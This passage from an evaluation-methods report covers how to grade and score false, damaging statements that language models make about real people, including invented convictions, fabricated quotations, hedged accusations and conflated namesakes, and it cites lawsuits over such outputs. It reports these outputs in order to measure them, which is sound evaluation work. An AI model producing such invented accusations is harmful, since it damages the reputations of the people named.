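The level measures the harm that would follow "if people believed the claim", so the claim's credibility doesn't affect it. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley observe in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) that models fill false reports of crimes with made-up quotations from reputable sources, where a real report would have real ones. Such quotations make readers more likely to believe that Marrant is a thief, but they don't change what would happen to her if readers did believe it. An annotator can note the invented evidence in a separate field.

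The level also leaves out distress. *Not My Voice!* (2024), a taxonomy of harms from speech generators, lists slander and false accusations as harm to reputation, and lists emotional harms separately as harm to the mind. A false statement about a dead child may upset someone more than a false claim that they went bankrupt, but the bankruptcy claim would damage their reputation more.

### Hard cases

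The next table applies the scheme to seven invented statements.

| Response | True record | Category | Strength stated | Strength supported | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A court convicted Marrant of theft. | Prosecutors charged her, and the trial has not begun. | Crime | Convicted | Charged | Serious |
| Marrant, the Ghent accountant, went to prison for arson. | Another Ilse Marrant did. | Crime | Convicted | None | Grave |
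| Marrant told a newspaper, "I never read the accounts I sign." | She never spoke to the newspaper. | Professional misconduct | Guilt stated as fact | None | Serious |
| Marrant won a national accountancy prize. | She did not. | Nothing discrediting | No entry | No entry | Slight |
| Some reports suggest that Marrant may have stolen from a client. | No such reports exist, and she stole nothing. | Crime | Suspected | None | Serious |
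| Marrant's late uncle took bribes as mayor. | He did not. | Crime | Guilt stated as fact | None | Grave, with a note that he is dead |
| Marrant sexually assaulted a client at work. | She did not. | Crime, professional misconduct and sexual conduct | Guilt stated as fact | None | Grave |

#### A charge reported as a conviction

The first statement gets a lower level than a wholly invented conviction because the charge is real and Marrant would have lost some clients over it anyway. If the court had acquitted her, the statement would be further from the truth and the level would be grave. Grading only the extra harm gives a model a milder label for exaggerating the record of someone already in trouble. But grading the total harm would blame the model for damage that an accurate answer would also have done.

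Two lawsuits filed in June 2026 concern this kind of exaggeration. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits*, a post on a law blog, counts them as the eighth and ninth American suits over allegedly defamatory AI output. Sergii Grybniak sued Google and X over AI summaries of a civil case that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had brought against him. The SEC alleged that he had sold crypto tokens in an unregistered offering and misled investors about it.

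A federal court found that Grybniak had broken the registration rules. It declined to rule on the fraud allegations before trial because the facts were in dispute. The parties then settled, and Grybniak agreed to a $100,000 penalty without admitting or denying the allegations. According to his lawsuits, the AI outputs nevertheless cited a federal court ruling as proof that he committed securities fraud, and similar outputs continued after he told the companies about the errors.

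In one sample, the chatbot Grok attributed the fraud finding to both the SEC and a federal court. The Volokh Conspiracy calls the SEC attribution "quite true" and the court attribution apparently incorrect. An annotator who accepted that reading would split the sentence into two claims and grade only the one about the court. The annotator would label that claim's stated strength "found liable" and its supported strength "charged."

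The other labels are harder to choose. Securities fraud can be a crime, but the SEC's case was civil, so an annotator might choose professional misconduct, either alongside crime or instead of it. The level depends on how much a court finding of fraud would add to a public record that already contains the SEC's accusation and a registration violation. It could add a lot for an investor deciding whether to trust someone with money. Two annotators could follow the instructions and still disagree, so the pair of strength entries may be more reliable here than the level.

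#### Two people with one name

In *Battle v. Microsoft*, another American lawsuit, the disputed output combined information about two people with similar names. It attributed the acts of a convicted terrorist to Jeffrey Battle, a technology expert (Binns and Edwards, 2024, *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*). Each part of such a text may be true of one of the two people. A fact-checker who searches for the name and the crime will find a real conviction and may mark the claim as true.

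The annotator therefore has to decide who the response is about before checking any claims. In the table, "the Ghent accountant" identifies one Ilse Marrant, who was not convicted of arson. If the response gave only the name, the annotator could use the prompt to decide which person the user meant. If the prompt doesn't make that clear either, the claim doesn't identify anyone well enough to grade. The same text may also falsely describe the Ilse Marrant who was convicted of arson as an accountant, but that isn't discrediting.

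#### False quotations

A false quotation is a false statement about the person quoted, even if the quoted words are true. Its category depends on what saying those words would reveal about the person. Marrant's supposed remark is a confession of professional misconduct. An invented racist remark would be labeled "other discredit", and an invented comment on the weather would be labeled "nothing discrediting".

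Quotations should have their own rule because they are common. Unverified quotations were the largest of six types of hallucination in the data from Rawte and colleagues, with more than 42,000 sentences.

Where a quotation appears can matter more than its content. Binns and Edwards report that a clickbait website quoted Binns, a professor at Oxford, on whether an AI could replace an actor in the Harry Potter films. He had no memory of speaking to the site, which wrongly placed him at Cambridge. They assume that a language model wrote the quotation, though they can't prove it. Thequotation doesn't denigrate him, but they think that association with such a website could lower his reputation. An annotator would label the quotation "nothing discrediting". The annotator would also write out, as a separate claim, the implication that Binns gives interviews to a disreputable site, and might label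 it "other discredit" at a slight or moderate level.

#### Flattering falsehoods

The invented accountancy prize is still an error, and an unweighted error rate should include it. If people believed it, Marrant's standing would rise. Someone who later found out it was false might think she had made it up, but that is a consequence of disbelieving the claim. The label changes if the model attributes the boast to her in a false indirect quotation, such as "Marrant tells clients that she won a national prize", because readers who know the truth would then take her for a liar.

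Praise for one person can also be an accusation against another. If a model falsely credits Marrant with exposing a fraud by her business partner, the annotator should record a harmless claim about Marrant and a damaging one about the partner.

#### Hedged accusations

The phrase "some reports suggest" weakens an accusation but doesn't make it true. The annotator can check whether the reports exist, and if they don't, the statement is false. Binns and Edwards explain that in English law, a person who repeats a libel is in principle as responsible as its original author, so attributing an accusation to someone else offers little protection.

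Hedging can affect how firmly a text asserts guilt and whether readers believe it. The annotator should record the words "may have stolen" in the entry for strength. They can also lower the severity level, because people who accept only that Marrant is under suspicion may keep her on, so the level in the table is serious instead of grave. A general warning that the chatbot makes mistakes doesn't change the accusation, and the annotator should note it separately.

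*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) makes the related criticism that existing taxonomies label a text's relationship to a reference but not its relationship to the reader. A well-hedged falsehood that the reader discounts therefore gets the same label as a confident one that the reader acts on. Recording strength partly answers this criticism, but an annotator still can't know what a particular reader did with the answer.

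#### People who have died

Both hazard lists cover only living people, and AILuminate expressly permits false, damaging statements about people who died at least 25 years ago. Neither AILuminate rule covers someone who died last year. Models often write about dead people, and although a dead person can't lose a job, a false claim that a late mayor took bribes could affect his family and successors.

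In the illustration, the annotator grades the claim as if the person were alive, but also records that the person is dead. Evaluators who care only about living people can then filter out statements about the dead. If a model falsely reports that a living person has died, the claim may be inconvenient, but it normally doesn't discredit them.

#### Statements in several categories

A false accusation of sexual assault at work belongs in the categories for sex, law and work. Binns and Edwards report a case that raised the same issue, in which ChatGPT accused Jonathan Turley, an American law professor, of sexual harassment, apparently without basis. Cossio describes a similar case in which the model cited an article that didn't exist. An annotator who could choose only one category would have to decide which of the three caused the damage, and different annotators would choose differently.

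Llama Guard can list more than one violated category for a response, and a scheme for reputational harm can likewise let annotators assign several categories to one statement. Each statement should still get a single severity level covering all its consequences, since grading it once per category would count the same consequence, such as a lost job, more than once.

### Public figures and private people

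A false statement may damage a public figure more than a private person because more people care about it, or less because the public figure can reply. ChatGPT named Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, as a guilty party in a bribery scandal in which he had been the whistleblower. Both his complaint and the correction drew wide publicity. A private person with the same complaint might never reach the people who had read the accusation.

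Public figures can reply to a claim and more people are interested in them, but neither is a good reason to give them all a different level. The ability to reply affects how long people believe a claim, while the level already assumes that they believe it. The number of interested people is a question about audience. It is also hard to decide who counts as a public figure, since many people are well known only in one town or profession, and annotators who disagreed about someone's fame would also disagree about the level.

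The harm level should take the person's role into account. A false claim of an affair may do little to an actor but could lead to a priest's removal from his post, whether or not anyone outside the parish has heard of him. The annotator should therefore predict the consequences for the actual person and separately enter "public figure" or "private person", so that evaluators can report results for private people alone.

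### Audience size

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, sued over a severe accusation with a small audience and lost. ChatGPT had told a journalist that Walters had embezzled money. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, finds the result hard to dispute on the facts. The journalist was the only recipient, knew ChatGPT's limitations, had seen several warnings and concluded that the statement was false before acting on it. There was no evidence of tangible harm to Walters's reputation.

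If the severity level took audience into account, the same false statement could be slight when few people read it and grave in a widely read search summary. The label would then describe one occasion on which the statement was made, instead of the statement itself. Annotators would also have to invent an audience for most test prompts, and a model's results would depend on the audiences they invented.

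Leaving audience out also has a drawback, because a level of "grave" for the Walters statement poorly describes what actually happened to him. The illustration therefore has separate fields for the number of known recipients, whether they believed the claim, and whether the response came from a private chat or a page that many people see. Who the recipients are also matters, so if an evaluator knows that the user was checking references, the record should include that.

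## How do graded errors become a score?

Once annotators have assigned severity levels, an evaluator still has to combine errors of different levels into a result for the whole model. The usual method multiplies the number of errors at each level by a weight, adds the products and divides by the size of the test:

S = (w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + … + wₖnₖ) ÷ N

Here n₁ is the number of false statements at the lowest level and w₁ is the weight of that level, and so on up to the highest level, k. N is the size of the test, such as the number of biographies. A higher score, S, is worse. If every weight is 1 and N is the number of claims, S is the unweighted error rate.

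Suppose two models each write 1,000 biographies. For simplicity, "minor" here covers the slight and moderate levels of the illustrative scheme, and "severe" covers serious and grave. Model A makes 18 minor errors and 2 severe ones. Model B makes 40 minor errors and no severe ones. The table gives the weighted totals, with a minor error always counting as 1.

| Weight of a severe error | Model A | Model B | Better model |
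|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a plain count) | 20 | 40 | A |
| 3 | 24 | 40 | A |
| 11 | 40 | 40 | Tie |
| 24 | 66 | 40 | B |

A and B tie when 18 + 2w = 40, so w = 11. Anyone who thinks a severe error is less than 11 times as bad as a minor one should prefer A, and anyone who thinks it is worse than that should prefer B. The annotators' labels can't determine w, because they only rank the severity levels.

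The weight of the lowest level matters just as much, since a ranking depends on the ratios between weights. An evaluator might give a wrong graduation year a weight of zero, reasoning that it harms nobody's reputation. If all the minor errors were like this, B would score zero and A would be the worse model regardless of the weight given to a severe error.

### What to divide by

Translation evaluators have long used scores of this kind, mostly under a framework called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). *LQM* (2026), a recent variant, gives a translation of L words the score

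max(0, 100 × (1 − sum of the errors' weights ÷ L))

with weights of 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. Dividing by length makes sense for translation, because a longer text offers more chances to go wrong. It has an odd effect on accusations. If an invented conviction counts as critical and is the only error, a 100-word biography of Ilse Marrant scores 75 and a 500-word one scores 95, although the conviction would do her the same damage in both.

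Very short texts have the opposite problem, since a single critical error in a 25-word answer reduces the score to zero. The European Parliament, which also divides weighted penalties by length, treats any sample under 1,500 characters as if it had 1,500.

Dividing the total by the number of errors gives their average severity, which is a poor basis for ranking. With a severe weight of 3, A averages 1.2 and B averages 1.0, so A looks worse even though its total is lower. A could improve its average to 1.1 by getting 20 more dates wrong.

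Dividing by the number of biographies avoids these problems but favours models that write little, so an evaluator should also publish the average length and the share of requests each model refused.

### One number, separate rates or a limit

An evaluator can publish a single weighted score, publish a rate for each level, or set a limit on the worst level. The three forms describe A and B quite differently.

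| Form of report | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One weighted score | 24 or 66, depending on the weight | 40 |
| Separate rates per 1,000 biographies | 18 minor, 2 severe | 40 minor, 0 severe |
| A limit of one severe error per 1,000 biographies | Fails | Passes |

A single score ranks any number of models and is easy to track from one release to the next. But a reader who sees only that A went from 66 to 42 can't tell whether it lost one severe error or made 24 fewer mistakes about dates and fares. (It must have been the former here, since A had only 18 minor errors to lose, but a reader with one number wouldn't know that either.)

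Separate rates require no weights, and readers can apply their own. But the rates don't always produce a ranking, as with A and B, and there can be many of them. Four severity levels across five discrediting categories make 20 rates, plus one for claims that discredit nobody. With only two severe errors in total, most categories would have no severe errors.

A limit suits a buyer or a safety team that has to say yes or no. Commercial translation offers a precedent. *Business Critical Errors* (2022), a conference presentation, defines a group of errors that customers especially care about, any of which makes a translation "unfit", however good its language is otherwise. MQM's usual pass mark instead applies to the total score, so good work elsewhere can compensate for a terrible error.

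The limit is also crude. B passes no matter how many dates it gets wrong, and a model with three severe errors fails just as one with fifty does. The result also depends heavily on the boundary between levels, since an annotator's choice between moderate and serious may determine whether a model passes.

A report can give both a weighted score and separate error rates. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on questions that general physicians had sent to specialists. It reported a severity-weighted score and the share of cases in which a system's advice could cause severe harm, which ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. For statements about people, the most useful report would probably give the separate rates first, followed by any weighted score and its weights.

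### How little two severe errors can prove

Two severe errors are weak evidence that A is dangerous. If such errors occur independently and at a constant rate, their number in 1,000 biographies follows a Poisson distribution, and an observed count of 2 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 7.2 for the expected count. A's true rate could therefore be as low as one severe error in about 4,000 biographies or as high as one in about 140.

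B's clean record is weak evidence too. If B's true rate of severe errors is p, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 biographies is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. B could therefore average three severe errors per 1,000 biographies, more than A made in this test, and still have a 5% chance of making none. If both models had the same true rate and made two severe errors between them, both errors would come from the same model half the time.

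Heavy weights make the total more uncertain. For independent Poisson counts, the standard error of a weighted total is the square root of w₁²n₁ + w₂²n₂, which squares each weight. With a severe weight of 3, A's total is 24 with a standard error of 6. With a weight of 24, it is 66 with a standard error of 34, and B's total of 40 is less than one standard error away. (The formula is only rough when a count is as low as 2.) An evaluator who believes that falsely reporting a conviction is 24 times as bad as a minor error can use that weight, but the resulting ranking of these two models would depend heavily on chance.

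A limit on severe errors has the same problem. A model whose true rate is two severe errors per 1,000 has about a 14% chance of making none in a test of 1,000, and would then pass even if the limit were zero. Whoever sets the limit should therefore specify whether it applies to the observed rate or to the top of its confidence interval.

Larger tests narrow the interval slowly. If A made 20 severe errors in 10,000 biographies, the interval would be about 12 to 31. To show with 95% confidence that a model's rate is below one in 10,000, an evaluator would need about 30,000 biographies with no severe errors. Min and colleagues' estimate for checking biographies by hand works out to $4 each, so that test would cost about $120,000 before any grading. Testers could find severe errors with fewer prompts by asking about people with little public information about them, or about invented lawsuits.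 Such a test is good for comparing models, but its rates don't describe ordinary use.

The Poisson interval also assumes that errors are independent, which they often aren't. A model that confuses Marrant with a convicted namesake may repeat the mistake in all ten biographies of her. Wu and colleagues similarly presented each medical case in several versions. To calculate their intervals, they repeatedly drew whole cases at random, with all their versions, and measured how much the results varied. An evaluator of biographies should likewise draw whole people, with all their biographies, and will usually get a wider interval than the Poisson one.

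### How other fields set their weights

Wu and colleagues weighted mild, moderate and severe harms 1:8:24. To choose these weights, they tried many combinations on a grid and checked how much the ranking of models changed when they moved one step in any direction. They measured the similarity between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, and picked the lowest weights that reached 0.95. At that value, roughly one pair of models in 40 changes places.

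This procedure protects a ranking against small changes in the weights. It doesn't establish that one severe harm is as bad as 24 mild ones, or show which of two very different weights is right. In the example of A and B, a weight of 3 is stable because 2 and 4 give the same ranking, but a weight of 24 is equally stable and gives the opposite ranking. Very heavy weights also tend to look stable, because the ranking then depends almost entirely on the severe errors.

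An error counted as severe only if all three physicians who rated it chose that level. Otherwise it dropped one level, so a single dissent could reduce its weight from 24 to 8. Wu and colleagues adopted this rule because judgments of severe harm are noisy and carry the most weight. For accusations, the same rule would make the count of grave errors more trustworthy but would miss some statements that most annotators considered grave.

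Much lighter weights appear in a set of questions about images of battlefield first aid. Kim, Chng and colleagues (2026), in *A doctrine-grounded visual question answering dataset for Tactical Combat Casualty Care*, defined a "risk-weighted hallucination rate":

RWHR = (sum of the weights of the wrong answers) ÷ (number of questions the model answered)

Questions about bleeding, airways and breathing have a weight of 3. Those about intravenous access, a clotting drug and hypothermia have a weight of 2, and those about paperwork have a weight of 1. The score is the average penalty per answer, so it can exceed one, and it is undefined for a model that answers nothing.

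For biographies, an evaluator has to weight each error after annotators have seen it, because the request "Tell me about Ilse Marrant" can produce either a wrong graduation year or an invented conviction. Weighting by the question's topic, so that every mistake about a tourniquet gets a weight of 3, wouldn't work here because both errors would get the same weight.

Some questions in the set can't be answered from the images, and a model that answers them anyway adds to its penalty. Of the five models Kim and colleagues tested, Qwen2-VL-7B recognised treatments best, with 85% correct. But it declined only 26% of the unanswerable questions and had the worst risk-weighted rate, 0.92. InternVL3-38B recognised fewer treatments (74%), but it declined 93% of the unanswerable questions and had the best rate, 0.42. The counterpart in biographies would be a model that is accurate about famous people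 but makes up facts about everyone else.

Kim and colleagues fixed their weights in advance and then had two physicians rate how serious errors would be. The average ratings were 1.0, 2.05 and 2.4 for topics with weights of 1, 2 and 3. The ratings rose with the weights, but the gap between the top two groups was smaller than the weights imply. The physicians' individual ratings also agreed poorly, and only seven items were in the lowest group. Kim and colleagues call the weights specific to their dataset and say the weighted rate should not replace unweighted results.

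MQM has used weights the longest and still has no fixed set. *Preliminary Stage*, part of an MQM tutorial, gives default weights of 0, 1, 5 and 25 for neutral, minor, major and severe errors, but leaves the final choice to the manager of each translation project, because an error that is critical in one project may be minor in another. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) gives MQM's suggested weights as 1, 5 and 10. It compares them with other sets on two random samples of 5,000 translations and finds that 1, 5 and 10 produce the most stable rankings.

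Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, kept the weight of a minor error at 1 and tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error. They chose 5 as the best balance between keeping the ranking stable and distinguishing between systems. They left out the "critical" level because they expected annotators to disagree about where it began. A designer could do the same for reputational harm by merging the serious and grave levels, but an invented reprimand would then count as much as an invented murder conviction.

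Some evaluators score errors with the level numbers themselves instead of choosing separate weights. *Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (2026), which grades mistakes in text that software reads from images, places its five levels at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. This spacing is still a choice of weights, since it makes the worst error four times as bad as one at the second level.

Applied to A and B, these published weights split on both sides of 11.

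| Source of the weight | Top weight relative to a minor error | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 3 | 24 | 40 | A |
| *Equal CER, Unequal Damage* | 4 | 26 | 40 | A |
| Freitag and colleagues, major error | 5 | 28 | 40 | A |
| *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* | 10 | 38 | 40 | A |
| Wu and colleagues | 24 | 66 | 40 | B |
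| *Preliminary Stage* | 25 | 68 | 40 | B |

Nobody designed these weights for reputational harm, so an evaluator who borrows one needs a reason beyond its being published. Even "the MQM weights" could mean 10 or 25, which give opposite rankings here. The break-even weight of 11, where the ranking reverses, is more informative than any of the scores and takes one line to calculate and publish.

### When weights barely matter

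In some tests the weights hardly affect the result. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), a master's thesis, tested a system that answers questions about UK building regulations. The 150 questions had weights of 3 for life safety, 2 for compliance and 1 for general matters. The weighted error rate was the total weight of the wrongly answered questions divided by the total weight of all answered questions. The thesis compared this rate with the plain error rate over 97 runs.

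In relative terms, weighting changed the error rate by about 4%, when the largest possible change was about 17%. The average absolute change was only half a percentage point. In 87 of the 95 runs for which He could calculate an interval, the interval included zero.

The weighted error rate could not have been much higher than the plain one because most of the questions had high weights. The 150 weights add up to 386, an average of 2.57. Even if every error had been on a life-safety question, which had a weight of 3, the weighted rate would have been only about 1.17 times the plain rate (3 ÷ 2.57).

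The change was smaller still because the errors were spread fairly evenly across the levels. If a system gets 10% of the questions wrong at every level, it loses 10% of the weight at every level, and the weighted rate is 10% whatever the weights are. In general,

weighted rate − plain rate = (covariance of weight and error) ÷ (average weight)

where the covariance is zero if errors are no more common on heavy questions than on light ones. Unreliable weights also pull it towards zero. When He's questions were rated again without sight of the first ratings, only 91 of the 150 weights came out the same, so part of the small effect may be due to noise.

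Changing the weights can reverse the ranking of two models only when their errors differ in their mix of severity levels. Suppose model A made 18 minor errors and 2 severe ones, and model B made 36 minor errors and 4 severe ones. Severe errors are a tenth of the total for both, so B's score is twice A's at any weight. An evaluator can check the mix first, and may find no need to argue about weights.

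The mix of mild and severe errors differs between systems in several fields. *HALAS* (2026) uses GPT-4o mini to grade the severity of text that speech-recognition systems invent. Some systems mainly added harmless words, though over 25% of their inventions were severe. In others, more than 38% were severe.

Rankings by score can therefore differ from rankings by error count. In *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a test of four models on Saudi dialect and culture, human scorers recorded 466 errors. GPT-5.6 made the fewest errors but did not get the highest score, partly because some of its individual errors were severe. Claude Opus 5 made the most errors and had the lowest average score. The test had only 31 prompts, which is few for ranking models with similar scores.

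In a larger example, Freitag and colleagues had professional translators annotate ten sets of Chinese-to-English translations. One of the human translations had the highest penalty for minor errors, yet it came second overall because it had far fewer major errors than any machine translation. DeepMind's system had the second-lowest penalty for minor errors but came eighth.

### Where weights for reputational harm could come from

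Public surveys of crime seriousness are the most obvious source of weights. In an American survey that Marvin Wolfgang and colleagues published in 1985, respondents gave numbers to descriptions of crimes, using a bicycle theft as the reference point. Such answers provide the ratios needed for weighting, as well as a ranking. A designer could divide the number for embezzlement by the number for fare-dodging to set their relative weights.

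But those numbers measure how bad people think a crime is, including what it does to the victim, not what happens to someone wrongly believed to have committed it. The two can differ. The public may rate a violent assault well above embezzlement, but an accountant might recover from a false report of a fight in her youth and never work again after a false report of stealing from clients. A survey of crimes also doesn't cover illness, affairs or professional misconduct that breaks no law, and answers from 1985 may be out of date.

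Damages awards in defamation cases would cover all the categories and are measured in money. But each award depends on the size of the audience, the claimant's income, the defendant's conduct and the local rules of evidence. Most of the $350,000 jury award in *Dun & Bradstreet* was punitive, so treating the full sum as the harm of a false bankruptcy claim would count punishment of the credit agency as injury to the claimant.

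Awards also come from unusual cases, since many people harmed by a false statement never sue, and parties often settle privately. Unadjusted awards would not measure the severity level in the illustrative scheme, which deliberately leaves audience out. An analyst could try to adjust for audience and income, but would need many awards for similar accusations.

Paired comparisons ask people which of two false statements would do more damage to the same person. This is an easier question than asking for a number, and it can include every category. A standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each statement a strength s and assumes that people choose statement i over statement j with probability

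sᵢ ÷ (sᵢ + sⱼ)

If 90% of respondents say that a false embezzlement conviction would hurt Marrant more than a false fine for fare-dodging, the first has nine times the strength of the second. Using 9 as the weight would be a mistake, because it measures only how consistently people choose one statement over the other. Those respondents might all think the conviction is slightly worse, or a hundred times worse. When everyone agrees, the ratio has no upper limit, so it is least usable as a weight in the clearest cases.

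An evaluator could instead ask respondents whether it is worse to falsely report that one person has a conviction for embezzlement or that 11 people have each paid a fine for fare-dodging. Varying the second number until respondents are undecided gives a weight directly. That weight reflects how they would trade a large harm to one person against small harms to many, which is a moral judgment as much as a prediction, and their answers may shift with the wording or order of the questions. To rank A and B, though, an evaluator wouldn't need the exact number at which respondents are undecided, only good evidence that it is above or below 11 for most people.

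## Do annotators agree on how damaging a statement is?

The comparison of models A and B depended on two errors that annotators had labelled severe. If a severe error has a weight of 15, A's total is 48 and B's is 40, so B is the better model. If another annotator called one of those two errors minor, A's total would fall to 34 and A would rank first. A severity-weighted score can therefore depend on whether annotators agree about a few statements.

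Nobody appears to have measured how well annotators agree on the damage done by false statements about real people. The closest evidence comes from related tasks, mainly a German experiment on insulting tweets.

### How to measure agreement

Suppose two annotators each sort the same 100 false statements into severe and not severe.

| | Second annotator: severe | Second annotator: not severe |
|---|---|---|
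| First annotator: severe | 4 | 3 |
| First annotator: not severe | 3 | 90 |

They agree on 94% of the statements. But two people who rarely use the label "severe" would agree on most statements even if they assigned it at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Each annotator calls 7% of the statements severe, so pₑ = 0.07² + 0.93² ≈ 0.87, and κ = (0.94 − 0.87) ÷ (1 − 0.87) ≈ 0.54. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa describes agreement on the severe labels better than the 94% does, because each annotator labeled seven statements severe and only four of those were the same.

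Kappa is imprecise with so few severe statements. It would have been 0.69 if the annotators had agreed on five severe statements and each marked two that the other did not, and 0.39 if they had agreed on three and each marked four that the other did not. An approximate 95% confidence interval around 0.54 runs from 0.2 to 0.9.

Kappa also depends on which statements are in the test. Suppose 80 of the 90 statements that both annotators passed were wrong dates that nobody would call severe. Without them, agreement falls to 70% and kappa to 0.34, although neither annotator has changed a label. An evaluator should therefore report agreement on discrediting claims separately from agreement on all claims.

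Basic kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad, which is a poor fit for ordered levels. Choosing "serious" when a colleague chooses "grave" is a smaller disagreement than choosing "slight". Krippendorff's alpha takes this into account, and also allows more than two annotators and missing labels:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

For ordered labels, the distance between two levels is the number of labels annotators gave to the levels in between, plus half the labels they gave to each of the two levels. The formula squares these distances, so large disagreements count heavily.

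Suppose two annotators each label 50 statements slight, 20 moderate, 20 serious and 10 grave, and disagree about ten of the 100. Alpha is 0.98 if all ten disagreements are between serious and grave, and 0.66 if they are all between slight and grave. Kappa is 0.85 in both cases.

The distances alpha uses between labels depend on how common each label is. In this example, the distance from serious to grave is less than half the distance from slight to moderate, because few statements are serious or grave. In a weighted score, the gap between serious and grave is usually the larger one. An evaluator can fix this mismatch by using the score's weights as the label values and squaring the differences between them. With invented weights of 1, 3, 8 and 24, alpha for the disagreements between serious and grave drops from 0.98 to 0.73.

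If annotators give numbers instead of levels, such as a rating from 0 to 100, the usual statistic is the intraclass correlation. One common version is

ICC = σ²ₛ ÷ (σ²ₛ + σ²ₐ + σ²ₑ)

where σ²ₛ is the variance between statements, σ²ₐ is the variance due to some annotators being stricter than others, and σ²ₑ is everything left over. If these are 4, 1 and 3, the correlation is 0.5. For the average of five annotators, the last two terms shrink to a fifth of their size and the correlation rises to 0.83.

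The higher figure means that a different panel of five would probably produce similar averages, but individuals may still disagree. If half the population thinks a false claim of an affair is trivial and half thinks it ruinous, large panels will keep producing the same average, even though almost nobody would give that rating.

### How often researchers report agreement

Many evaluations of hallucination give no agreement figure. In *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025) surveyed 64 evaluations by human annotators, published between 2019 and 2024 in major language-processing conferences and journals. Of these, 27 did not report agreement, although one of the paper's charts puts the number without an agreement metric at 20. They classed agreement as high in 20 of the others, medium in 15 and low in two.

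Those results probably flatter the field. Schmidtová and colleagues suggest that researchers who found poor agreement may have left it out, perhaps because they feared that reviewers would reject the paper. They argue that low agreement can reflect a subjective task instead of careless work, and they ask reviewers not to use it as a shortcut to rejection. This matters for severity levels, where some disagreement is likely even among careful annotators. (The survey's own coding has no agreement figure either. One researcher coded each paper, and two later rechecked the results.)

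### Lawyers, students and crowd workers on German tweets

*From Legal to Technical Concept* (Zufall, Horsmann and Zesch, 2019) gives the most detailed comparison of expert and lay judgments. A 2017 German law required social networks to delete illegal posts after a complaint, within 24 hours if they were evidently illegal. Zufall and colleagues wanted to know which offensive tweets broke the criminal law on defamation, and whether people without legal training could help identify them. They turned the law into a series of yes-or-no questions.

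1. Is the tweet about a living individual? Is it about a specific group? If the answer to both is no, the tweet isn't punishable.
2. Is it disparaging? If not, it isn't punishable.
3. Is it a factual claim? If so, the procedure stops.
4. Is it an abusive insult, meaning one that breaks a taboo and contributes nothing else? If so, it is punishable.
5. Is it about a topic of public interest? Is it abusive criticism, meaning that its main purpose is to offend? If only the first is true, the tweet usually isn't punishable. If only the second is true, it usually is. If both or neither are true, a judge would have to weigh free expression against the person's honour, and the procedure gives no answer.

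The procedure does not assess factual claims further, because German law protects true ones and a court has to take evidence to determine which are true. Zufall and colleagues worked only with the text of each tweet. A scheme for grading false statements about people has to continue from that point, starting with claims that a fact-checker has already found untrue.

The question about disparagement is still relevant. Under German law, a statement is disparaging if it alleges a shortcoming that could lower someone's social standing. This is close to a test of whether the statement discredits them at all, but it doesn't measure how much damage the statement would do.

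The team took 1,100 tweets, mostly about German politics, from an existing collection. Earlier annotators had marked 844 of them as offensive. A qualified lawyer answered the questions for every tweet, and a second lawyer answered them for a random 200. The team then gave a simplified manual to students from other subjects and to paid crowd workers. Three people labelled each tweet, and the team used the majority answer. The table gives the kappa values.

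| Question | Between the two lawyers | Students against the lawyer | Crowd workers against the lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living individual | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Specific group | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Disparaging | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| Factual claim | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| Abusive insult | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| Public interest | 0.86 | 0.39 | −0.04 |
| Abusive criticism | 0.68 | 0.22 | −0.05 |
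| All answers together | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The lawyers agreed well, even when every answer had to match. The students did moderately well on disparagement, but matched the lawyer's full set of answers for only 38% of tweets. The crowd workers did little better than chance on most questions. A single student or worker would usually do worse than these figures suggest, because they are based on the majority answer of three people.

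The lay annotators, who were students, tended to be more lenient than the lawyer about what was disparaging. Zufall and colleagues give the example of a writer who says he isn't sure whether John knows what he is doing. A lawyer would read this as alleging a shortcoming, while many other readers would take it as ordinary grumbling. The lawyer's reading is correct for applying the German statute, but a reputational-harm scheme predicts how ordinary people would treat John, and the students may be better guides to that.

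The high values for the later questions call for some caution. The lawyers gave the same answer on disparagement for 92.5% of tweets, which is too low a rate to produce a kappa of 0.87 if the only possible answers are yes and no. The two figures are consistent if skipped questions counted as a third answer. In that case, part of the 0.87 comes from lawyers agreeing that a tweet was about nobody in particular and therefore skipping the disparagement question.

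Early answers affected the other results too. Someone who wrongly decides that a tweet is about nobody skips the remaining questions, which can produce as many as five more errors. The lawyers' disagreements were therefore concentrated in the same tweets, and they agreed on all seven questions 82% of the time. If they had disagreed on each question at the same rates but independently, that figure would have been only about 60%.

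Zufall and colleagues also trained a classifier to answer each question. They used an LSTM, a type of neural network common before today's large language models, so the results are mainly of historical interest. It was 73% accurate on disparagement. It was 97.7% accurate on factual claims, but only because they were so rare. It correctly identified none of them, so its F1 score for "yes" was zero. (F1 combines the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of true cases found.) The tweets included at most about 25 factual claims, so a random 200 would have contained at most about five. The lawyers' kappa of 0.82 on factual claims is therefore based on very few of them.

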